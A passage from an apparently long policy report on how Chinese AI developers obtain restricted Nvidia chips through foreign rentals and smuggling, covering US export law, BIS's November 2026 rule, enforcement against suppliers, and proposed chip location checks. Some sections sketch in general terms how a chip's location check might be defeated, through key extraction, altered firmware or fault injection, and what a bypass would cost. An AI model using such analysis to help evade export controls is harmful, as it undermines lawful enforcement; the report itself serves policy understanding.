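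ByteDance's Malaysian cluster is 12 to 18 times the size of the one DePue estimates for K3. Its 36,000 chips equal about 90,000 H100s, or one-seventh of Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A single rental agreement could therefore supply more computing power than most smuggling networks, at a fraction of the black-market price and with Nvidia's approval. ByteDance would have had little reason to buy smuggled chips while it could make such agreements. This reasoning has been weaker since November 2026, when BIS imposed a licence requirement on remote access.

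Ant Group falls between the two types of buyer. DePue estimates that Ant's Ling-3.1-flash needed 1,100 to 1,650 chips, which would cost $77 million to $116 million at the Malaysian price. Ant runs Alipay, one of China's two dominant mobile payment services, and could pay that without raising capital.

Alibaba and Tencent both own stakes in Moonshot, and Tencent is one of DeepSeek's largest outside backers. A shareholder with tens of thousands of chips abroad could rent some to a start-up, which would explain how the start-up uses racks without appearing in any purchase record. No public evidence shows that this happened with K3 or V4-Pro.

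### Programming around a slower chip

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which it trained on H800s, best shows what its engineers can do. An H800 exchanges data with other chips in the same server at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for an H100.

Slow links were a particular problem for V3 because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The experts are spread over many chips, so at almost every layer the system must send each token to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. If the links can't keep up, the chips sit idle.

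DeepSeek's engineers permanently assigned 20 of each chip's 132 cores to handling this traffic so that the other 112 would not have to wait. They wrote parts of the communication code in PTX, a language closer to the chip's machine instructions than the Nvidia tools most developers use. They also changed the model to suit the network, limiting each token to experts on at most four servers, and arranged the work so that a chip could calculate on one batch of data while exchanging results from another.

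DeepSeek's main run lasted about 54 days, and the company reported that it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. This is hard to achieve because a fault in one chip or cable can stop the whole run. Few teams have kept thousands of chips working on one job for weeks, but DePue's estimates suggest that Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant have now done so or come close. Moonshot reportedly trained across several data centers, which would have been harder still. MiniMax says it has an in-house infrastructure team and wrote its own software for training on large clusters owned by other companies.

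John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, wrote in January 2026 that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support. He cited records in which Nvidia described "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Chip makers routinely help large customers this way, but the records make it harder to tell how much of V3's efficiency came from DeepSeek's own staff.

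### Moving models to Huawei chips

A company that could train its models on Chinese chips would not need to take risks to get Blackwells. DeepSeek moved partway toward this with V4. According to Reuters and *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, DeepSeek gave Huawei a copy several weeks before release so that Huawei could adapt its software, but did not give Nvidia or AMD early access.

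This work was about running a finished model. Moving its training to different chips is much harder. A company running a model can divide its users among many servers, so a slow or broken chip affects only a few people. A training run needs all its chips at once, and its software must also run every calculation backwards to compute the corrections to the weights. DeepSeek reportedly struggled when it experimented with Huawei's chips, and V4's weights carry the Blackwell fingerprint.

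Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is a partial counterexample, since a well-funded Chinese company apparently trained it without Nvidia chips. Meituan says it used "superpods", which could be Huawei's large systems, though it named no manufacturer. Training this way may take more chips, electricity and engineers' time. Four other developers switched to Blackwell in 2026, which suggests that they thought these demands were too high.

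Huawei's chips can still reduce the demand for restricted ones. When DeepSeek serves users on Huawei chips, it frees Nvidia chips for training. Chinese officials have also asked companies to buy foreign chips only when necessary, so DeepSeek may have had political as well as technical reasons for helping Huawei first. That makes the arrangement weak evidence of how well V4 runs on Huawei's hardware.

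### Why tuning a chip is different from breaking its security

Defeating a location check built into a chip takes skills that have less in common with these engineering achievements than it might seem, so the same companies may not find it easy.

Someone who can reduce a training run's communication overhead by writing PTX may know nothing about defeating a location check. Nvidia documents the PTX language, and PTX programs run as Nvidia intended, under the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip and controls its functions. A location check would depend on a secret key inside the chip, which the chip uses to sign its replies to a server. To fake the replies, an attacker would have to extract the key, replace the firmware with an altered version that the chip would still accept, or find a flaw in how the check works. This requires people who look for faults in firmware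 or who work on the physical chip in a laboratory, for example by disturbing its power supply as it checks a signature.

DeepSeek's V3 report and MiniMax's account of its infrastructure team both describe work on speed and reliability. Neither describes an attempt to get around a chip's protections, but that is weak evidence that the companies lack the ability, since nobody would publish such an attempt in a technical report or a prospectus.

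Some of the ability carries over. Engineers who write low-level GPU code learn how drivers, memory and cores behave, which helps them find software flaws. Rebuilding servers without the manufacturer's support, as DeepSeek's suppliers reportedly did, also takes practical knowledge of the hardware. Alibaba is probably better placed than the start-ups because its subsidiary T-Head designs AI processors and must employ people who know how designers build keys and firmware checks into a chip.

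The cost of hiring specialists would not deter any of these companies. Twenty specialists at MiniMax's average pay would cost about $5 million a year, or 2% to 4% of the price of K3's cluster. Recruiting them and giving them enough chips to experiment on would be harder than paying them. Physical attacks can destroy a chip, and each chip destroyed would cost $70,000, or several times that on the black market.

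## What the buyers risk: law, enforcement and reputation

The accused developers can afford restricted chips and the staff to run them. Their risk depends on how far US law reaches and how often the US government enforces it. The maximum penalties for a foreign buyer are severe, but it has mostly pursued people who sell and ship chips. Enforcement has affected buyers mainly when suppliers, landlords and lenders stopped dealing with them or their contractors.

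### How US law reaches a buyer in Beijing

Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. They still fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, because the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips.

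The regulations also bind people who took no part in the export. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to buy, store, use, finance or service a controlled item while knowing that someone broke the rules in supplying it. BIS counts awareness that a violation is highly probable as knowledge, so a buyer can't avoid liability by deliberately not asking. A developer that buys rebuilt Blackwell servers from a dealer in Shenzhen would therefore probably violate US law by using them, even if it had never dealt with Nvidia.

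A company that rents chips abroad has a better defence. If a Thai data center bought its chips lawfully, there is no earlier violation for the tenant to know about. BIS weakened this defence in November 2026 with its disputed assertions about earlier remote-access arrangements.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil fine of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and can bar a company from receiving US exports.

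For a large illegal purchase, the maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction. The chips for Kimi K3 would have cost $140 million to $210 million at the Malaysian price, so the maximum fine on an illegal purchase of that size would be $280 million to $420 million, or 5% to 8% of what Moonshot raised between May and July 2026. At the likely black-market price of late 2025, the maximum would be $500 million to $750 million.

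Fines would be difficult to collect, and a company without US assets could ignore them. China has no extradition treaty with the United States and does not hand over its own citizens, but the company's executives would have to be careful where they travelled. In 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at the request of the United States on fraud charges connected with sanctions on Iran, and she could not go home for almost three years.

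Under Chinese law, selling the chips inside China is reportedly no offence, and a Chinese court would have no reason to enforce an American licensing rule. The buyer could still get into trouble with Beijing, which restricts imports of Nvidia chips for its own reasons, if someone imported the servers under a false customs declaration. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 also lets the government act against organisations that help foreign states carry out discriminatory measures against Chinese firms, so a Chinese supplier that gave its sales records to US investigators could be taking a bigger legal risk than one that kept quiet.

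### Whom Washington has punished

The American chip-smuggling prosecutions described earlier are against sellers and brokers, not end buyers. The Justice Department has taken the lead in a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) found no report of charges. As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have charged, fined or blacklisted DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Ant Group or ByteDance over chips.

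The US government has taken formal measures against several large Chinese developers. BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, before any of the Blackwell allegations. The Pentagon put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies that same month, and the Trump administration added Alibaba in June 2026 (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). Being on the Pentagon's list mainly affects contracts with the US military and does not stop a company from buying chips. BIS explicitly based only one of these measures on the risk of chip diversion, the November 2026 listing of Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex.

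A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can add a company to the Entity List without prior notice. According to Bot Mutiny, Apex's listing covers every item subject to US export regulations, and BIS will presume that it should refuse licences. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* that it is unclear which specific findings led to the decision to list Apex.

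Apex's listing leaves Alibaba itself free to buy whatever US rules otherwise allow. Apex belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company owned by Alibaba Group, according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026). In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending listings to companies that a listed firm owns, but it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Even in force, the rule would not affect Alibaba, because it applies to a listed company's subsidiaries and not to its owners.

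Alibaba's more immediate problem is the money Apex has already paid. On 18 June 2024 Apex gave Megaspeed an advance of up to nearly $474 million, according to Singapore records that Bloomberg obtained. Customs data suggest that Megaspeed's Nvidia imports began within a week. Megaspeed offered shares in its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix as collateral, and Liang reports that Speedmatrix also pledged IT and network equipment to Apex.

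Apex may now find that collateral hard to use. If Megaspeed could not repay, Apex would want the servers, but moving US-controlled equipment to a listed company requires a licence that BIS would probably refuse. The much larger deposits in Megaspeed's later records could face the same problem. A buyer that pays in advance through an intermediary keeps its name off the chip purchase, but it can lose the money if Washington blacklists the intermediary.

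### What changed for Zhipu

Zhipu has been on the Entity List for almost two years, which makes it the best test of what listing does to a developer. US officials alleged that the company was working with China's military, according to eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO*. *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation*, from the regulatory news service MLex, predicted that the listing would hurt Zhipu's foreign partnerships.

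Investors were not put off, and almost a year later Zhipu became the first large developer of AI models anywhere to list on a stock exchange. It sold shares in Hong Kong at HK$116.20 each, valuing the company at $6.7 billion, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The legal news site Conventus Law reported that the sale raised about HK$4.35 billion. Eleven cornerstone investors, who commit to buying before the public offer, took more than two-thirds of that. Linklaters, a London law firm, advised Zhipu on Hong Kong and US law.

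The listing's effect on Zhipu's hardware is harder to measure. eWeek wrote that it had limited Zhipu's access to certain US technologies and suppliers. In DePue's study of model weights, Zhipu's newest readable models still matched Hopper after four rivals had moved to Blackwell. A survey of model documentation found that Zhipu was the only notable developer to disclose training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Both findings are what one would expect if the listing had cut Zhipu off from new Nvidia hardware and pushed it towards Huawei.

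But models from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun also still matched Hopper, and none of these companies was on the Entity List when DePue studied the models. Zhipu could have chosen Huawei for political reasons, or because it had the engineers to make the chips work. One company isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the Hopper match doesn't show when Zhipu got its chips.

The listing took away some of Zhipu's lawful options. When BIS opened a path for H200 sales in January 2026, the conditions it published in the Federal Register required buyers to screen out prohibited parties, including those seeking remote access. Zhipu could therefore neither buy an H200 under those terms nor rent one from an approved buyer, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance could at least apply. Beijing then held up most H200 imports, so Zhipu lost less than it otherwise would have.

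A blacklisted AI developer would have much less to lose than a company that depends on American parts, because most of what it would lose is hardware that the rules already keep from it. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned US firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment that had broken an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks and paid a $1 billion penalty to have the ban lifted.

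The big internet companies are more exposed than the start-ups. US rules let them buy the RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards they have reportedly ordered in bulk, and listing their parent companies would put that supply at risk. This threat depends on there being lawful sales to cut off, so each tightening of the general rules weakens it.

### The November 2026 rule

A rule BIS published on 19 November 2026 changed the law on renting chips abroad. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule treats a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary as Chinese, so registering one in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur no longer avoids the requirement.

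"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so about 758 of them reach the limit. The Blackwell figures below use Nvidia's rated speeds of 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second for a B200 and about 5,000 trillion for a GB200.

| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 eight-chip servers |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 42 eight-chip servers |
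| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | four racks of 72 chips |

(Epoch AI's rounder conversion of 2.5 H100s to a B200 would give about 300 B200s.)

The threshold is low compared with the clusters that trained leading models. DePue's best estimate for K3 is 2,000 to 3,000 GB200-class chips, which is seven to ten times over the threshold. The 2,400 chips that the Chinese engineers used in Malaysia in 2025 would have been about three times over it if they were H100s. MiniMax-M3's estimated 500 to 600 chips would exceed it by 50% to 80%.

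A patient developer could still do useful work below the limit. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for V3's main training run. On 758 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, that run would take about 146 days instead of the 54 it took. K3 would need about 600 days on 300 GB200s, which is too long for a company that releases a new model every few months.

Splitting a training run among several sites does not avoid the limit, because the sites must be networked to share resources and work as a unit, and BIS adds together the computing power of such "linked data centers". Separate experiments and serving users do not need those links, so a developer could spread that work among providers whose sites are not connected. The threshold also appears to apply to a data center's Chinese customers as a group. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping those customers' computing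 separate from everyone else's.

Formally, the licence requirement covers moving chips and changing their use, not renting them out as such. An operator that later lets Chinese customers use its chips can fall under the rule even if it took no part in the original export. Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

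That penalty would worry a growing data-center company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips. It would matter much less to an operator that already has the chips it wants, and almost not at all to Megaspeed, which BIS has already blacklisted. Some Chinese developers may therefore keep the foreign chips they now rent but struggle to get more.

The second part of the rule extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, through which many chips pass. BIS said these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if exporters report the shipments. Washington also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements.

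This should hinder smugglers as well as renters, because BIS would now have to approve orders like those in the Super Micro case before the servers shipped. How much diversion the approval step prevents depends on how well BIS checks applicants, since a front company with a convincing data center could also apply for a licence.

Some large customers may escape the rule because it exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which are a good part of what ByteDance and Alibaba do. A data center operator would find it hard to tell whether a customer was using its chips to recommend videos or to train a language model. It is also unclear whether the rule covers data centers inside the United States. Stan describes the requirement as applying to data centers anywhere, but a sale within the United States is neither an export nor an in-country transfer, a term BIS uses for transfers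 that take place abroad.

The rule could change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS also took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, so BIS officials must interpret and enforce a threshold they did not choose.

The rule removes much of the advantage renting abroad had over smuggling. A developer that wants thousands more chips abroad now needs a supplier willing to apply for a licence or break the rule. Even so, the black-market price in China had barely moved by early December.

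### How Moonshot and the landlords reacted

Moonshot's behaviour in these weeks gives some evidence of what it fears. Hess reported that in early November it was still looking for chips to rent in Europe. Two people told The Information that Moonshot scrapped its $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia the week the US announced the rule.

The deal was large enough for the rule to apply. If a Blackwell rents for $4 an hour, as guessed above for MiniMax, $150 million would rent about 4,300 chips for a year, or 14 times the threshold. That is almost nine times K3's estimated 4.3 million chip-hours, so Moonshot probably wanted the chips for something bigger, such as Kimi K4.

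Moonshot may have cancelled to stay within US law, or because the Indonesian data center could not deliver. A new contract did not qualify for the 90-day grace period, Indonesia was one of the five countries that now needed import approval, and Nvidia's suppliers would have had to apply for a licence for a Chinese customer. Moonshot would have cancelled in either case, so the cancellation shows that the rule stopped this deal, but not how Moonshot would behave if a supplier offered to ignore it.

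The disputed rental in Qingyang suggests the opposite. If the financing papers Stan described are genuine, Moonshot agreed to rent B300 servers that could not lawfully have reached China without a licence. It would be rational for a company to use smuggled chips at home but rent lawfully abroad, because US pressure works best on foreign landlords and suppliers. Moonshot denies the Qingyang deal, so this is only one possible pattern.

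Bridge Data Centres, a landlord owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February 2026, after US investigators had begun asking questions and nine months before the Entity listing. US banks that had lent to Bridge's Malaysian operation then tightened their loan terms to protect themselves against possible violations of US law.

DayOne, a Singapore data-center company, started calling its lenders on 24 November, the day after BIS listed Megaspeed. It told them it would end its contracts with Megaspeed's unit Speedmatrix within 90 days, according to ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts, enough to run about 150 Blackwell racks at 120 kilowatts each, or some 10,800 chips. DayOne's plan to list in the United States is on hold, and people familiar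 with the plan said the company would need to remove every link to Megaspeed to win investors back.

No court had found Megaspeed guilty of anything. Its landlords acted because they needed American investors, banks and chips more than they needed one tenant. For a Chinese developer that rents computing power abroad, the most serious consequence of enforcement is probably that it can lose that power mid-project because of an accusation against its supplier, even if the developer itself is not penalized.

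### Silence about training hardware

Many developers no longer identify the chips they train on. Moonshot did not disclose which chips it used for K3, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Congress in April 2025 that a company would conceal illegal use because admitting it would help prosecutors prove that the company knew what it was doing, could expose the dealers who supplied it, and would invite being added to the Entity List.

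Companies with nothing to hide often don't disclose their training hardware either. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, searched the descriptions, code and linked papers of the roughly 4,000 most-downloaded models on the sharing platform Hugging Face for signs of the training hardware. They found none for at least 40% of the models, and signs of Nvidia for 1,581 of 3,876. Because a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, could count as a sign, the share of developers that name a particular chip must be lower.

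These figures limit how much one can infer from a company's silence about its chips. Suppose every developer that used chips illegally kept quiet, as did 40% of lawful users. Silence would then be 2.5 times as likely from an illegal user as from a lawful one, and learning that a company had not named its chips would raise a 20% suspicion of illegal use to about 38%. The effect is smaller for closed models. Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch AI has hardware information for only 38% of the notable ones, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses which chips trained which model.

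A change in what a company discloses is more informative. DeepSeek and Moonshot both named their chips when they trained on H800s, which they could have bought lawfully. Moonshot has not named the chips it used for K3, and this silence coincides with the change to Blackwell that DePue found in the weights.

A developer's silence about using Nvidia chips can have an innocent explanation. Chinese officials want companies to buy foreign chips only when necessary, so a developer that lawfully rented Blackwells in Thailand would still gain nothing at home by advertising it. Companies tend to publicise hardware that pleases Beijing. Meituan announced that it had trained LongCat-2.0 on specialised AI chips, and Zhipu documented its work on Huawei's. Because Washington and Beijing both give developers a reason not to mention Nvidia, an outsider cannot tell from silence alone which government a company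 had in mind.

### Whether the accusations cost the companies anything

If the allegations damaged the accused companies' reputations, their fundraising should show it. DeepSeek and Moonshot are the best test because the accusations against them are old enough to have had an effect, whereas DePue did not publish the evidence against MiniMax and Ant until November 2026.

DeepSeek closed a funding round of more than $7 billion in June 2026, about four months after a US official accused it of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Its largest outside backers, Tencent and CATL, were already on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, so they had less reason to worry about how US officials viewed DeepSeek.

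Moonshot's case is stronger evidence because its partners include American companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Google were still negotiating to host K3 after Michael Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot in July, and the company's valuation rose to about $50 billion by October. Moonshot also still planned to list in Hong Kong, with help from American banks, after Bloomberg reported on the Qingyang documents.

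Users did not leave either. Five days after Kratsios's post, Moonshot released K3's weights for anyone to download. Feng reported growing overseas use of Chinese open models and an argument in Silicon Valley over whether the United States should ban them. Alibaba's cloud unit announced that its own chips could run K3, and a platform based on Huawei's chips was also adapted for it. People can download a model without signing a contract with its developer, so a customer who disapproves of Moonshot's conduct can keep using K3.

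The comparison does not prove that the accusations did no financial harm. Moonshot was accused in the same month that it released its best model, and investors might have paid even more without the White House's statement. The accusations also remained unproven, and an indictment or an Entity listing could frighten American banks and cloud companies more than a post on X did. Zhipu's flotation suggests that a company could still list in Hong Kong after such a step, though Zhipu was accused of a different offence and had a year to reassure investors.

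So far, the reported threat to Moonshot's listing comes from Beijing, whose data-security investigations could delay it.

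## Whether such buyers would accept chips with location checks

American penalties have rarely reached the companies that end up using restricted chips, so lawmakers have focused on the chips themselves. Location verification is a technical check of where a chip is operating. If Nvidia applied it to every chip it exported, a developer seeking smuggled Blackwell chips would have to decide whether they were still worth buying.

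Whether these buyers would accept such chips depends mainly on what happens when a chip fails the check. Nvidia's current checks, and those Congress is close to requiring, would give investigators a lead but apparently leave the chip working, so a developer in Beijing could use it without bypassing the check. A chip that stopped working in the wrong country would be an obstacle, but Nvidia says it doesn't make one.

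### How a timed reply limits a chip's distance

The approach that many researchers favour relies on the speed of light. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, called such delay-based schemes the most promising option. They use a feature that advanced AI chips already have: each chip holds a unique secret key and can sign messages with it, which lets a customer confirm that the chip is genuine. A check has three steps:

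1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against its record of that chip.

The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the chip is at most v × t ÷ 2 away.

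Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the message travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or anywhere further north.

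A chip in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, should pass this test easily. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds to reply over fibre. The margin is smaller for landmarks closer to China. Bangkok is a little over 800 kilometres from the southern tip of Yunnan, so a landmark in Bangkok would need a reply over fibre within about 8 milliseconds to rule out a chip in Yunnan.

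A fast reply is much more informative than a slow one, because congested networks and indirect cable routes also add delay. A chip in Johor with a poor connection could take 50 milliseconds to reply and look no different from one in Beijing. Regulators would have to treat a slow reply as a reason to ask questions, but they could keep such cases rare by placing landmarks close to the main data centers. Brass and Aarne accept that the method is much less precise than GPS, but consider it harder to falsify and precise enough for export controls.

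A chip can reply to a location check only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the checks therefore give little information about chips in transit or in storage. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that data centers often kept servers in boxes for weeks or months, and that Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A lack of replies from chips in those boxes would have looked normal.

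If a data center says its servers are running, it is suspicious when their chips don't reply to location checks. Dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case could not have sent signed replies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using signed replies to confirm what inspectors see. They also cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year, or nine in every 2,000. If 2,000 chips stopped replying within a few weeks, as might have happened at the sites that allegedly supplied DeepSeek, ordinary faults could not explain it, though a power failure or a bankruptcy might.

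A capable adversary can evade such checks. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is still worth having if it makes smuggling more expensive.

### What the checks cost and what Nvidia already runs

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. In August, Nvidia reported quarterly data-center revenue of $89 billion, which is more than $12.5 million every 20 minutes.

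*Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, compares timed replies with other ways of tracking chips. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained the results in an interview by Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?* The team assessed physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes timed replies, on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. The simulations depend on assumed costs and detection rates, but a result that holds in every scenario would take a large error to reverse.

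Avellar and Grunewald rate short-notice requests to send in chips as highly effective. A US official would pick chips at random by serial number, and the owner would have to ship them to a nearby embassy within a day or two. CSET, however, judged that mail-in inspections fall short on security. Both would reserve physical inspections for following up suspicious results.

Nvidia has already built much of what the researchers describe. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that its Fleet Intelligence software started as an optional service and became generally available for free in May 2026. Data centers use it to monitor the health of their GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software also uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at their authorised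 locations, and that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If Nvidia ran landmarks for these GPUs alone, the annual cost would be $25 to $125 a chip.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use the software, so that BIS can audit the identity and location of their chips (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia will also keep sending inspectors to customers' sites, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

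The requirement makes it hard to argue that tracking is impractical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed mandatory tracking as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who worked on the technical questions, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

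The coverage is still modest. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, more than the roughly 100,000 that EconoTimes reported for the whole programme. The new requirement also applies only to neoclouds, not to companies and universities that buy servers for their own use. Huang told senators that the smuggled chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer".

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

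The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks for advanced chips sent abroad. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as saying that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips go after the initial export. The checks would help the agency decide where to send its few investigators.

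The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. By July its supporters were trying to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

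*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last the three bills needed to go into the defence package. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, expected Congress to pass all three by the end of the year (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). The Chip Security Act was not law as of 5 December. The year before, Nvidia had helped get another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's defence package at a late stage.

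As drafted, the Act would let companies choose between facility inspections, their own attestations and location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America, so it would not necessarily bring in timed replies. Faisal describes the options as location tracking or inventory monitoring. Inventory software failed CSET's test of security, and a company's attestation about its own chips would hardly do better. If Congress keeps these options, a seller could comply using a check that CSET considers inadequate.

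The bill also does not require chips to stop working. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would let a chip work only inside a set area.) The quoted words don't stop Nvidia from adding such a mechanism, although the group takes them to mean that the Act forbids it.

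### What happens when a chip fails the check

The consequences for a buyer in China differ greatly between three possible designs.

| If a chip turns up in China | Effect on the supplier | Effect on the end buyer | Must the end buyer defeat the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check only reports | Investigators learn whose chips are missing | Fewer sellers and higher prices | No |
| Nvidia also withholds support and future sales | The supplier loses repairs and its next order | Little, if the buyer had no support anyway | No |
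| The chip stops working | Its customers want their money back | The cluster is useless | Yes |

A check that only reports a chip's location mainly exposes the supplier. Nvidia's records would lead investigators to the company that first bought the chips, typically a front company in Southeast Asia. A developer that bought them two or three transactions later could keep training on them. A reply from inside China might narrow down the region, but it would not identify the developer.

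This could still reduce the supply, because a front company whose chips went missing would struggle to place a second order. The incentive to try once would remain, however. At the likely prices of late 2025, a seller could charge about $55,000 more than the lawful price for a Blackwell, or roughly $110 million more for an order of 2,000. Feldgoise said that the added cost could deter some smuggling, but that the amount was "unknowable".

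The threat of losing support or future sales matters most to companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. A neocloud abroad depends on repairs, software updates and access to the next generation of chips. Nvidia was already using this leverage in November, when it reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). But the threat works only if Nvidia's resellers enforce it too. According to McGuire, Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia put it on its no-sell list in June 2025.

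Neither design would hinder a developer that rents chips abroad. A server in Johor passes the check if Nvidia's records list it there, no matter who uses it over the network. Avellar and Grunewald treat the user's identity as a separate problem and propose background checks on customers and audits of cloud providers. BIS's November rule on remote access matters far more to these developers than any location check.

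Only a chip that stops working if it fails the location check (a "locked chip" below) would force the end buyer to deal with the check. No public evidence shows that Nvidia has ever sold one, so nobody has observed how Chinese developers would respond. The arguments that follow are inferences from how they have behaved with ordinary chips.

### Why a large buyer might accept a locked chip

The strongest reason is scale. Suppose, for illustration, that a way around the lock cost $10 million to develop and then worked on every chip of the same model. At $70,000 a chip, a $200 million cluster has about 2,860 chips, so the bypass would add $3,500 a chip, or 5%. A dealer with 20 chips, worth $1.4 million, would have to spend $500,000 a chip, about seven times the price of the chip.

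| Chips in the order | Cost at $70,000 each | A $10 million bypass adds |
|---|---|---|
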